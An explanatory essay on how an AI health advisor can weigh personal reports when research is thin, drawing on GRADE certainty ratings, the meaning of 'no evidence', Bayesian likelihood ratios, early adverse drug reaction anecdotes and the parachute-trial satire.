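# How AI advisors should weigh lived experience when scientific evidence is thin

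## What counts as lived experience, and how scientific evidence is ranked

AI advisors are chatbots and similar programs that people consult much as they would a doctor, a pharmacist or a knowledgeable friend. Research has not settled many of the questions people ask them. Evidence is *thin* when studies are missing, too small to decide anything, or in conflict with each other. The advisor then has to rely mostly on people's reports of what happened to them. How far it should believe those reports is partly a question of medicine and statistics, and partly a question of what a person can know from having been through something.

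Suppose someone asks whether a breathing trick will stop their hiccups. In *Interventions for Hiccups in Adults*, Kishi, Nakawaga and colleagues (2025) searched three databases and found 23 studies with ten or more participants. Only six were randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Five tested drugs and the other tested acupuncture combined with cupping, so none of the six tested holding your breath, being frightened or drinking water upside down.

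*Hiccup Relief Using Active Prolonged Inspiration* (Stacey and Bassett, 2024) describes 21 people who happened to have hiccups while visiting Stacey or Bassett. Each learned to breathe in as far as possible and then keep trying to inhale, with the throat open, for 30 seconds. All 21 said the hiccups stopped at once. But hiccups nearly always stop anyway, 20 of the 21 people had the ordinary, short-lived kind, and there was no comparison group. Stacey and Bassett also coached anyone who got the technique wrong until they got it right, which gave the hiccups more time to pass. They advise caution about the result and doubt that anyone can run a proper prospective study of something so brief and sporadic.

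An advisor can answer this question badly in two ways. Saying "There is no evidence that this works" is defensible as a statement about trials, but many listeners will take it to mean that the trick fails. Saying "Trust your experience" treats a run of successes as proof. These errors are over-skepticism and over-deference, which mean giving a report less or more weight, respectively, than its evidence supports. A good answer would explain that nobody has tested the trick properly, and that although it worked 21 times out of 21 in one published series, hiccups usually stop on their own, so the record proves less than it seems to. It would add that trying the trick takes half a minute, and that hiccups lasting more than two days warrant seeing a doctor because in rare cases they come from an underlying disease.

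### What a person can know from having been there

Lived experience is what a person knows from having gone through something, rather than from studying it. Smith (2025) complains that scholars in many fields rely on the term without defining it well, and *Being in a position to know*, a 2025 article on mental healthcare, finds that many researchers agree the conceptual basis of "experiential knowledge" is weak. *Exploring the value of lived experience in a mental health research centre* quotes an older definition from Borkman, "the truth learned from personal experience with a phenomenon". "Truth" is too strong a word, because people can draw a false lesson from a real event. The paper adds that experience becomes knowledge only when people reflect on it and compare it with what others went through.

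Lived experience is different from anecdote, testimony and common knowledge. An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases, collected without a comparison group. Testimony is a claim offered or accepted on someone's word. Common knowledge is what most members of a community believe and expect each other to believe, usually without knowing who discovered it. When a man tells a chatbot that holding his breath cured his hiccups, he draws on lived experience, his account is an anecdote, and anyone who believes it because he said so is relying on testimony. If he adds that everybody knows this works, he is appealing to common knowledge. Common knowledge may summarize thousands of separate observations or come from one story repeated thousands of times, and it is hard for people who share the belief to tell which.

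A single sentence about an experience often packs in four claims, and they need different kinds of support.

| Claim | In the hiccup case | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|---|
| The experience happened | "My hiccups stopped" | Having been there |
| It follows a pattern | "They stop whenever I do this" | A fair count of successes and failures |
| X caused it | "The breathing stopped them" | Knowing what would have happened without X |
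| It will happen to others | "It will stop yours" | Knowing how far other people are alike in the ways that matter |

The speaker's authority is greatest at the top of the table and decreases further down. It is almost complete for sensations. *'It feels like my metabolism has shut down'*, a study of a primary care consultation, describes experiences to which the person has "primary, sole and definitive epistemic access". People can lie or misremember, but an advisor has no measurement that could overrule someone's report of pain.

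A pattern is harder to establish from experience, because people more easily remember the times a remedy worked than the times it did nothing. A diary kept day by day therefore deserves more belief than a recollection of the same months. Causation is harder still. To know that the breathing stopped the hiccups, a person would have to know how long they would have lasted without it, which nobody can observe. An outsider who knows how long hiccups usually last may be better able to estimate this than the person who had them. Whether the trick will work for somebody else depends on facts about other people, and having tried it once gives hardly any advantage in judging those.

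In general, an advisor can believe that someone's relief was real and still doubt that the remedy caused it. There are exceptions. Someone who touches a hot pan and gets a burn knows the cause about as well as the burn, because palms don't blister spontaneously. Much of the friction over personal reports comes from confusing what happened with what caused it, so that a patient hears "that probably wasn't the cause" as "that didn't happen". Advisors also commonly make the opposite mistake, letting respect for someone's pain lead them to agree with that person's explanation of it.

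Experience also reveals things that researchers would otherwise miss. *Multiple hats, one truth*, an article on lived experience in mental health, lists examples such as everyday realities, unintended consequences and gaps in services. Reports of these are mostly claims that something happened or keeps happening, and people who have been through an illness speak with most authority on claims of that kind.

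### How GRADE ranks evidence

Clinical research tests claims about cause and about what will happen to other people. An evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how well they guard against error. Randomised trials usually rank near the top because researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by chance. In an observational study, patients or doctors choose the treatment, and the patients who get it may be richer, sicker or more careful than those who don't. Statistical adjustment removes some of these differences, but rarely all of them. Case series such as the 21 hiccup cures rank lower still because everyone in them got the treatment, which leaves no comparison group.

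Most guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, using a starting point and a set of adjustments instead of a fixed ranking. Seven papers in the medical journal BMJ set out the current essentials in 2025 under the name Core GRADE.

A panel first defines its question by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). According to *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), it can then rate its certainty that the treatment has any effect at all, or that the effect reaches the *minimal important difference*, the smallest change that patients perceive as important. Lived experience therefore has a place in the official method well before anyone grades a study, because only people in pain, for example, can tell a panel how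 much relief is worth having.

Next comes the starting level. Trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Five problems can then pull the rating down.

- *Risk of bias* covers flaws in how investigators designed or ran a study, such as letting patients know which treatment they got. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, give the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by about one day, while those at high risk found 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the better trials alone and left the rating where it was. Had the weaker trials dominated, they would normally have lowered it.
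- *Imprecision* means that the range of plausible effects is too wide. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the estimate was 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If 5 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest difference that matters, the whole range clears it. If the line is at 10, part of the range falls short and the panel lowers its certainty, although the data are the same.
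- *Inconsistency* means that studies disagree without a good explanation.
- *Indirectness* means that researchers studied different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question. Thirteen of the 23 hiccup studies that Kishi's team found included patients with cancer, who may be a poor guide to a healthy person after a fizzy drink.
- *Publication bias* arises when disappointing studies stay in a drawer. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36, investigators left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they had been positive.

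Ratings can also rise. A well-conducted observational study gains one level if the treated group's risk is more than double or less than half the untreated group's, and two levels if it is more than five times or less than a fifth, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce gaps that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had roughly four and a half times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify one level. A dose-response gradient, where more exposure brings more effect, can also raise a rating, though such gradients have misled people. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among heavier coffee drinkers, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* also allows a higher rating when any remaining bias would probably have worked against the observed effect.

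Case series are almost always rated as very low-certainty evidence, with an exception that is important for personal reports. When a harm hardly ever occurs without the treatment, a comparison group would have shown a rate near zero, so lacking one matters little. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people after outpatient colonoscopies, which found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Bowels very rarely perforate on their own in a given month. The uncontrolled data therefore gave high-certainty evidence of harm, for the same reason that one can trust the man with the burnt hand.

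Applying these rules takes judgement. When a reviewer complained that they gave too high a rating to one tiny trial, Guyatt replied, on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, that the reviewer must have misapplied them, since a rating should match the overall judgement of informed people. That is sensible, but it means informed people can arrive at different ratings, as they did over exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome.

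GRADE recommends different wording for each level of certainty. At high certainty, a panel writes that a treatment improves an outcome; at moderate certainty, that it likely does; and at low certainty, that it may. At very low certainty, the panel writes, "We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit". For a finding of little or no benefit, which is a separate conclusion, the panel writes that the treatment has, likely has or may have little to no benefit, depending on the certainty. A "very low" rating therefore describes how poorly the studies establish the treatment's effect. It isn't a probability that the treatment works, so an advisor who reports it as "probably useless" is making a claim the rating doesn't support.

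### Two meanings of "no evidence"

The same confusion surrounds the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest." The physician R. S. Braithwaite calls these the six most dangerous words in evidence-based medicine, in a JAMA essay that BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reprinted. By his count, they appeared 3,055 times in the MEDLINE database. He points out that nobody has run a trial of looking both ways before crossing a street, so there is "no evidence" that it saves pedestrians. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty*, complains that science journalists use "no evidence" both for ideas that are very likely true but unchecked and for ideas that researchers have firmly refuted.

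The phrase can mean either that nobody has looked or that people looked and found nothing. Braithwaite adds a third possibility, the close call, where a treatment helps some patients and harms others. He wants doctors to drop the phrase and say which situation they are in. One of his replacements lets doctors draw on experience by saying that the science is inconclusive, but what they have seen or otherwise know suggests X.

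In January 1994, during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, Britain's Chief Medical Officer said there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE caused Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans (quoted in Cummings, 2015, *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*). The statement was accurate, but diseases of this family can incubate for decades, so evidence was unlikely to have appeared yet even if BSE did cause the disease. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE had passed to humans.

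Cummings contrasts this with a claim about scrapie, a related disease of sheep. Brown and colleagues followed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in France for 15 years, reviewed the world literature, found no case of transmission from sheep, and concluded that scrapie does not infect people. Their failure to find a case did count as evidence, because absence of evidence weighs against a claim when the relevant facts have had time to emerge and someone has searched them thoroughly. Cummings calls these conditions closure and exhaustive search.

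Cummings tested whether ordinary readers notice the difference by giving 879 people aged 18 to 65 eight short public health stories, presented as a reading comprehension exercise. Half the stories were real and half invented. Each contained a "no evidence" statement, and the stories varied in whether the evidence was complete and whether anyone had searched it properly. In one, a committee considered all the data from trials of a new asthma drug in several thousand people and concluded that there was no evidence the drug was unsafe. Respondents then had to say whether it was safe. The table gives the share who accepted the conclusion suggested by the "no evidence" statement.

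| What the story described | Invented case | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence, thorough search | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Complete evidence, limited search | 33% | 17.6% |
| Incomplete evidence, thorough search | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Incomplete evidence, limited search | 10.3% | 20% |

People judged this inference better than complaints about the phrase suggest. They mostly accepted it where it was sound and mostly rejected it elsewhere. A 50-year-old man compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure. The finer ordering is less reliable because each condition used only one story, so the subject may explain some of the differences. Also, more people accepted reassurance about BSE, which had the worst evidence, than about genetically modified food.

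These figures are only partly reassuring, because Cummings's respondents could read how much evidence existed and who had searched it. Officials in the BSE years seldom volunteered those details, and an advisor who says only "there is no evidence" omits them too. People seem able to discount the phrase correctly when they have the details, which is a good reason to provide them.

### How far a report should move a belief

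*Absence of Evidence*, a post on Allen Downey's website, gives a simple Bayesian test for whether a report counts as evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis if it would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. By this test, an anecdote is nearly always some evidence, so what matters is how strong that evidence is.

Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and

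odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, measures the *weight of evidence*. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose a woman tells an advisor that her new watch strap has given her a rash. Before she describes the rash, the advisor puts the chance that the strap is irritating her skin at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then says that the rash has the exact outline of the strap. Suppose such a rash would appear 60% of the time if the strap were irritating her skin and 3% of the time if it were not. The ratio of these is 20, and multiplying the original odds by it gives 20 to 19, or a probability of about 51%. One good anecdote has made an unlikely explanation about as likely as not, but an advisor that ignored the low starting probability would be far too confident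 in it.

A second invented example has far more reports, but they are much weaker evidence. A million people try a new brand of tea, and 500 of them post on forums that it gave them a headache. Suppose 5% of people have a headache on any given day. That is the *base rate*, how often something happens regardless of the suspected cause. Even if the tea were harmless, about 50,000 of the drinkers would have a headache on the day of their first cup, and if one in a hundred of those posted about it, there would be 500 complaints. If the tea gave a headache to one extra drinker in every thousand, the expected number of posts would be 510. A count of 500 is almost equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9 and the reports barely change the odds.

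The example assumes that someone knows what share of sufferers post, but in practice nobody does. If the share were half as large, a tea that doubled the number of headaches would also produce 500 posts. People who drank the tea and felt fine had nothing to write about, so a reader sees the complaints but not how many people drank the tea. An advisor also can't multiply the ratio 500 times over, because people who have read the same alarming thread are not independent witnesses. Five hundred posts would be stronger evidence if almost nobody had the symptom without drinking the tea, and details of timing can make even a handful of reports convincing.

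The rule also measures how much a lack of evidence should count. Downey's post uses the example of unicorns. If explorers would have had a 99% chance of finding existing unicorns by now, their failure to find any is 100 times more likely if unicorns do not exist than if they do. If the chance were 50%, the failure would only halve the odds that unicorns exist. If nobody has looked, a lack of findings is equally likely either way, so it is no reason to change one's mind in either direction. This applies to breath-holding for hiccups, which nobody has tested in trials.

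Evidence usually changes a belief less than a headline suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* describes a "no evidence" story in the Financial Times about a study of whether the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was less lethal. In response to the study, forecasters on the site Metaculus lowered their consensus probability that it was less lethal from 72% to 63%, which cut the odds by about a third. The forecast soon rose to 80%.

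Forecasters who give numbers like these can check whether the numbers are reliable. *Calibration* is a match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true, so about 70% of the things an advisor calls 70% likely should be true. An advisor who treats every untested remedy as worthless is poorly calibrated, as is one who treats every sincere account as correct. But an advisor could be well calibrated by quoting the base rate to everybody and ignoring the watch strap, so a useful one must also separate strong reports from weak ones. Scoring rules, which grade probabilities against outcomes, reward both calibration and the ability to tell reports apart.

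### From belief to advice

Whether a remedy is worth trying depends on its benefit and downside as well as its probability of working. Suppose it has a downside *C* whether or not it works, and a benefit *B* only if it does. If its probability of working is *p*, the remedy is worth trying when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *B*.

The hiccup trick takes half a minute. If success would spare someone a quarter of an hour of hiccups, it is worth trying at any probability of success above one in thirty, and 21 uncontrolled cases are ample evidence for that. A man who suspects that his blood pressure tablets make him tired should be much surer before he stops taking them. If he values getting his energy back at 10 and the expected harm from going without the drug at 8, he should be more than 80% sure. These numbers are invented too, but they show the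 difference. A belief of 51%, though plenty for trying the breathing trick, is far too weak to justify stopping the tablets. It does justify calling the doctor who prescribed them, which takes little effort and may turn up a safer way to test the idea. The possible harm from delay also has to be counted. A man on his fourth day of hiccups loses nothing by trying the trick once, but he might lose something by relying on it instead of seeing a doctor.

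Braithwaite likewise reasons that holding back for lack of evidence makes sense when a treatment could do harm or use a lot of resources. When it is harmless and uses few resources, going ahead can be sensible, especially if experience suggests a benefit. Guideline panels also distinguish what they believe from what they advise. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. Weaker evidence leads to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances, and patients' values count in the decision.

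In special circumstances, a guideline panel can make a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes these as cases where the panel would have little to regret if later research proved it wrong. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines 15*, give the example of a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, who is bleeding inside the skull. The evidence for giving vitamin K or plasma is low-quality, but a panel can still recommend it strongly because the patient may die.

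## When a few uncontrolled reports are enough: drug reactions first reported in 1963

A report without a comparison group can be strong evidence, as with the man who burnt his hand. Drug side effects are a good test of how often this is true. Doctors have long published accounts of one or two patients who fell ill after taking a medicine, and enough time has passed to see which of the older suspicions were correct.

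For *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982), Venning, a medical officer at Britain's health department, went through the 1963 issues of the British Medical Journal, the Lancet and two leading American journals and picked out 52 reports that seemed to be the first alert to a suspected reaction. Choosing 1963 left 18 years for later evidence to show whether the suspicions were right. It was also the year before British doctors began reporting suspected reactions to the government on yellow cards. Five of the 52 reports were deliberate investigations of effects that researchers already had reason to expect. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes, often about a single patient.

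Venning first judged each anecdote on its own contents and found 28 convincing. Venning then searched for later evidence on the other 19 in three textbooks on drug reactions, two computerised databases of medical literature, and the department's files of yellow cards and death certificates. Later evidence had confirmed seven of them, and the remaining 12 were still unconfirmed after 18 years.

### What made a report convincing

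Each of the 28 reports had one of six features that made coincidence an unlikely explanation.

| Feature | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate onset | 5 | Collapse after a local anaesthetic (2 patients) |
| Reaction at the site of treatment | 4 | Loss of skin colour with local hydrocortisone (8 patients) |
| Known reaction, new route or product | 5 | Bleeding in the gut from a supposedly safe brand of aspirin (5 patients) |
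| Return on rechallenge | 5 | Milk production with methyldopa, a blood pressure drug (5 patients) |
| Known pharmacology | 8 | Water intoxication with oxytocin, a hormone used in childbirth (1 patient) |
| Rare event, repeated | 1 | Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, after degraded tetracycline (5 patients) |

Fifteen of the 28 reports described a single patient, so a large number of cases was not essential. Most of the features help by raising the likelihood ratio.

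When a reaction immediately follows a dose, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a person collapses about once a year for reasons unrelated to any drug. The chance of a collapse in the week after a dose is then 1 in 52, but the chance in the first 15 minutes is about 1 in 35,000. A coincidental collapse is therefore hundreds of times less likely within 15 minutes than within a week. However, the timing doesn't show whether the drug or the procedure caused the collapse, and some people faint at needles.

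When a reaction appears only at the site of treatment, such as skin going pale where a doctor applied hydrocortisone, the rest of the patient's skin shows what would have happened without the drug. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further and argue that some well-documented single cases need no confirmation. One kind is an injury whose location or pattern points unmistakably to the drug. Another is damage that consists of the drug itself, such as a kidney stone made almost entirely of triamterene, a diuretic. If the stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Aronson and Hauben also include reactions that a doctor can reproduce in a physical test, and infections in which the patient's microbe matches one in the product. Such a case establishes that the drug harmed this patient, but finding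 out how often it harms others takes a larger study.

Rechallenge means giving a suspected drug again after a break to see whether the effect returns. One of the 1963 reports described a patient who became short-sighted on the antibiotic tetracycline, and did so again on retaking it. If the drug were not the cause, the coincidence would have had to happen twice. Suppose the effect would appear by chance in one period out of 20, and a drug that had caused it once would do so again 80% of the time. A positive rechallenge then multiplies the odds that the drug is the cause by 16. Venning considered rechallenge the most satisfactory evidence of cause, whether it happened by accident or because a doctor thought it ethically justified. It is weaker when patients know what they are taking, because expecting harm can bring on symptoms, though expectation explains a headache better than it explains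 the production of breast milk. Aronson and Hauben therefore give more weight to rechallenge that the patient is unaware of or that includes a placebo.

Known pharmacology also helps, because it can give doctors reason to suspect a drug before any report arrives. Two patients had liver damage after taking phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant. Doctors had already linked five chemically related drugs to liver damage, so two cases that would have been weak evidence against an unfamiliar drug counted for more. The same reasoning applies when a drug known to cause a reaction is given by a new route. Doctors knew that corticosteroids could bring on a diabetic state, so when four patients developed one after using them on the skin, the main open question was whether enough of the drug had got into the blood.

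A plausible mechanism is also the easiest feature to abuse, because one is seldom hard to find. Three of the 12 reports that stayed unconfirmed had one. For example, hydralazine, another blood pressure drug, had caused benign tumours in animals, and oral contraceptives have a small measurable effect on the cycle of hair growth. A mechanism should raise the starting odds a lot only when it has already produced the same harm in people, as with phenoxypropazine.

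A few reports of the same event are more convincing when the event has a low base rate. Fanconi syndrome is rare, and so is taking degraded tetracycline, so finding five people with both is very unlikely to be chance. Another 1963 report described five patients who developed cancer while taking hydralazine, but cancer is common, and some people who take any widely used drug will get it. Venning found the Fanconi cases convincing at the time, but found the cancer cases unconvincing even 18 years later.

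### The 19 reports that needed more evidence

Later evidence supported seven of the reports that lacked these features, including reports of jaundice from the antipsychotic haloperidol and nerve damage from the antidepressant amitriptyline. The most serious was a report of a heart attack in a woman taking an oral contraceptive. A study backed the suspicion seven years later, but doctors generally accepted it only after further controlled studies, 13 years after the original report. Dismissing the first report as an anecdote would have meant ignoring a real and sometimes fatal harm.

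Eight of the 12 unconfirmed reports concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders such as agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Venning found no further published cases of these in 18 years. This counts against the reports but is not decisive, because a genuine reaction may recur very rarely, and journals may not publish a second case. Doctors had sent in a few yellow cards about agranulocytosis with amitriptyline.

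The other four concerned common conditions, so more anecdotes didn't help. Further reports did appear of women losing hair while taking oral contraceptives, but like the complaints about the tea, they would have kept appearing even if the pill didn't cause hair loss. Only a comparison between users and non-users could have shown whether it did.

The 19 reactions give some support to the pharmacological criterion. Venning labelled a reaction type A if it followed from the drug's known action, and type B if it was unrelated to the drug's normal pharmacology. Later evidence had confirmed four of the five type A reactions but only three of the 14 type B reactions. The numbers are small, and Venning applied the labels after the outcomes were known, which may have biased them, because researchers usually find a reaction easier to explain once they have confirmed it.

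### Whether 35 of the 47 were really correct

Venning describes 35 of the 47 reports (74%) as clearly correct, counting the 28 convincing ones and the seven confirmed later. But Venning warns regulators against relying on anecdotes without sorting them first, because up to about two-thirds of the 19 doubtful reports were false alarms. On this view, an agency can act on reports that meet the criteria and should seek verification of the rest.

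The figure of 74% is partly circular. Venning looked for later evidence only where reasonable doubt remained, so the 28 convincing reports counted as correct mainly because they had met the criteria, not because anyone had checked them later. The phenoxypropazine report could not be checked, because the drug was withdrawn from the market and there would be no more patients to study. The review shows outside confirmation for seven of the 47 reports (15%). The true share of correct reports is surely far higher, because it is hard to be wrong about a violent allergic reaction minutes after a dose. But these data don't show how reliable each criterion is, which limits their use for scoring an AI advisor.

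Venning suggested a better test of whether the criteria predicted later verification, using a larger series such as the first reports from 1964 to 1966. In a fair version, one group would score the reports without knowing what happened next, and another would look up the outcome of every report, including the convincing ones.

The reports also came from unusual witnesses, doctors who had medical records and test results to hand. The editors of four selective journals then decided which reports to print, and nobody knows how many weaker ones they turned away. Regulators at the time were also selective. A health minister told the British Parliament that the committee on drug safety accepted reports from people other than doctors only if the patient's doctor verified them (Hansard, 1981).

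Doctors don't filter what people post on the internet. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* reports that French researchers reviewed 5,149 forum posts in a study of six drugs and accepted only a quarter as potential case reports. The forum descriptions were less informative than those in France's official database, where patients and other lay people had supplied about 5% of the cases. But the forum descriptions included more unexpected reactions, so doctors may filter out some real discoveries as well as poor reports.

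An advisor therefore can't assume that 74% of the reactions people describe to it are real, or even the 37% (seven of 19) that later evidence supported among the doubtful reports. The criteria carry over better than these rates. An advisor can ask when the symptom began, where on the body it appeared, and whether it came back if the person happened to take the drug again. It can also look up whether the drug is known to cause the symptom and how common the symptom is without the drug. The answers could bring a bare "this drug made me ill" much closer to the better reports of 1963. The advisor should not suggest that someone repeat a dose that may have caused a serious reaction.

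### How often anyone follows up

Most suspected reactions are never studied closely enough to show whether the suspicion was right. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes an earlier project in which Loke's team followed up 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in five journals in 1997. Almost six years later, 52 of the 63 (83%) had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Some had still been added to the reference works that doctors consult. Of 48 drugs listed there, the Medicines Compendium had added the suspected reaction for 15 and the British National Formulary for seven. In each book, only one of the added reactions had been confirmed.

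The 2024 review by Loke and colleagues examined a newer kind of alert. Regulators now hold databases of millions of reports, and analysts search them for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one symptom. For example, if 4% of the reports on one drug mention hearing loss, compared with 1% for other drugs, that counts as a signal. Loke and colleagues found published signals for 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. By June 2023, no study had confirmed any of them, and a cohort study had found evidence against one, a supposed link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage.

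These signals are not directly comparable with Venning's anecdotes. An analyst who runs hundreds of comparisons will find some large differences by chance, and the databases don't record how many people took each drug. A careful account of one patient can include details that a count of reports leaves out, such as when the reaction began and whether it returned when the drug was given again. Loke and colleagues also allowed only a few years for a study of each signal to appear, whereas seven years passed before a study of the suspected link between the pill and heart attacks.

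Most of these suspicions are unconfirmed because nobody has investigated them, so the low confirmation rates don't show that 52 of the 63 suspicions from 1997 were false. Venning's total doesn't show that 35 of 47 were true, either.

Regulators often can't wait for confirmation. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) recorded the best evidence available before each product was first withdrawn. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was case reports. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group had only 26 products. The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

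A withdrawal doesn't show that the reports were right, because even a modest probability of a fatal reaction can justify withdrawing a drug when other treatments exist. Regulators also reached different decisions. Onakpoya and colleagues found that only 43 of the products left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in a single country. Some of those drugs may never have been on sale elsewhere, but the pattern gives little reason to think that every regulator who saw the evidence found it compelling.

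Rawlins points out in *Case reports* that the first sign that thalidomide caused birth defects came in a letter to the Lancet. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, found that the first alerts to 18 important reactions were almost always anecdotal. These cases are a strong reason to collect and read anecdotes. But an advisor can't use them to estimate how likely a new anecdote is to be true, because a list of confirmed reactions leaves out the reports that were never confirmed.

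### Benefits that need no trial

Uncontrolled reports establish benefits less easily than harms, because people usually take a remedy when they feel ill, often when they feel worst, and many of them would have improved anyway. The best-known argument that some benefits are still obvious is a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003). Smith and Pell searched the medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They noted that belief in parachutes rests largely on anecdote, and that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without one. They concluded that either common sense has a place in exceptional circumstances or the strictest champions of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for a trial.

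The argument works for parachutes because a fall without one is almost certainly fatal and wearing one makes an enormous difference, but it doesn't work for every treatment that looks good in practice. Smith and Pell themselves give the counterexample of hormone replacement therapy. Women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies, but randomised trials found that it increased the risk of heart disease.

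Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) took up the challenge in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They invited 92 people to jump from an aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. The 23 who took part, most of them investigators on the study, jumped from parked aircraft at an average height of 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

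The joke is a warning about trials. Doctors who are sure that a treatment works may refuse to let chance decide whether their neediest patients get it, so a trial may recruit only people with little to gain and then find no benefit. The plan for the study also shows that a very large effect can be detected in a handful of cases. Yeh and colleagues had calculated that 14 participants would be enough for jumps from 4,000 metres, where they expected 99% of the people without parachutes to die or be badly hurt.

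Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to define how large an effect must be to make a randomised trial unnecessary. They treat the effect as a signal and the normal course of the condition as background noise. Their proposed rule requires the rate of improvement with treatment to be more than 10 times the rate without it, and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance to be below 1%. They chose 10 on the same reasoning as GRADE's allowance for large effects, after simulations suggested that hidden differences were unlikely to explain ratios beyond about 5 to 10. Hormone replacement therapy, with a ratio of around 2, would not have met this rule.

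Their main example is a child with a plastic bead stuck up one nostril. A nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother closes the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth. The bead came loose within 10 seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of 10 seconds in which it had not moved. Dividing by a rate of zero would give an infinite ratio, so Glasziou and colleagues count half a success in the untreated time:

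rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440.

If the bead had been going to come out at a random moment, the chance of that moment falling in the treated period would have been about 1 in 720, or 0.14%. One case therefore passes both parts of the rule. But people are more inclined to report a success than a failure, so Glasziou and colleagues also looked for a series of patients, and found one in which the kiss worked for 15 of 19 children. Across all the case series that later reviewers could find, the success rate was lower, at about 60% (91 of 152). The first anecdote was enough to show that the kiss can work, but not how often it fails.

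A slower cure is harder to judge. Port-wine stains are birthmarks that hardly change in adult life. If one has stayed the same for 10 years and fades in the three months after laser treatment, the rate ratio is 80. But 10 years contain only 40 such periods, so by the reasoning used for the bead, the probability of a coincidence is about 2.5%. One patient therefore meets the first part of the rule but not the second, so two or three would be needed. Glasziou and colleagues call the single case relatively convincing and suggest strengthening it by photographing the stain every three months and asking people who don't know the dates to pick out the picture taken after treatment.

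The method depends on knowing what would have happened otherwise. That is easy for a stuck bead but hard for eczema, depression or migraine, which come and go by themselves. Glasziou and colleagues warn that individual experience is liable to mislead in those conditions, and that researchers usually need randomised trials. Unfortunately, people also try many remedies for these conditions.

Hiccups fall somewhere in between, and the result for the breathing trick depends heavily on how long each attempt took. If an average bout lasts 15 minutes, it has about a 1 in 30 chance of ending on its own in any half minute. If all 21 people in Stacey and Bassett's series had been cured in their first 30 seconds, the ratio would be about 30, well above the threshold. But some needed coaching before they got the technique right. If that stretched the typical attempt to five minutes, about a third of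 the bouts would have ended anyway and the ratio would drop to roughly 3. Timing each attempt from the start could make the next such series far more informative.

Doctors have often compared treatments to parachutes when the treatments didn't deserve it. *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine* (Xu and Prasad, 2022) updated a 2018 check by Prasad and other colleagues. The earlier team found that 35 of the 822 articles citing Smith and Pell's joke likened a specific medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had completed, begun or planned randomised trials of 22 of these practices. Six practices showed a significant benefit, five failed, five had mixed results, and the trials of the other six were unfinished or had stopped early. Where the team could measure the benefit, the treatment prevented the bad outcome for between 11 and 31 patients in every 100, compared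 with more than 99 in every 100 for a parachute.

The update found 21 more such claims, 14 of them tested. Xu and Prasad counted five as supported, seven as refuted and two as mixed. Some of the refutations are weak. One article had called medical imaging of critically ill patients common sense, but the trial used to refute this compared an immediate whole-body scan with ordinary imaging followed by selective scans. Both groups had imaging, so the result couldn't show that imaging was useless. Some of the practices most likely to be true parachutes, such as emergency airway management, have no trials because few doctors would agree to withhold them. Across the two checks, trials clearly supported 11 of the 30 practices with results, although medical articles had compared all 30 to parachutes.

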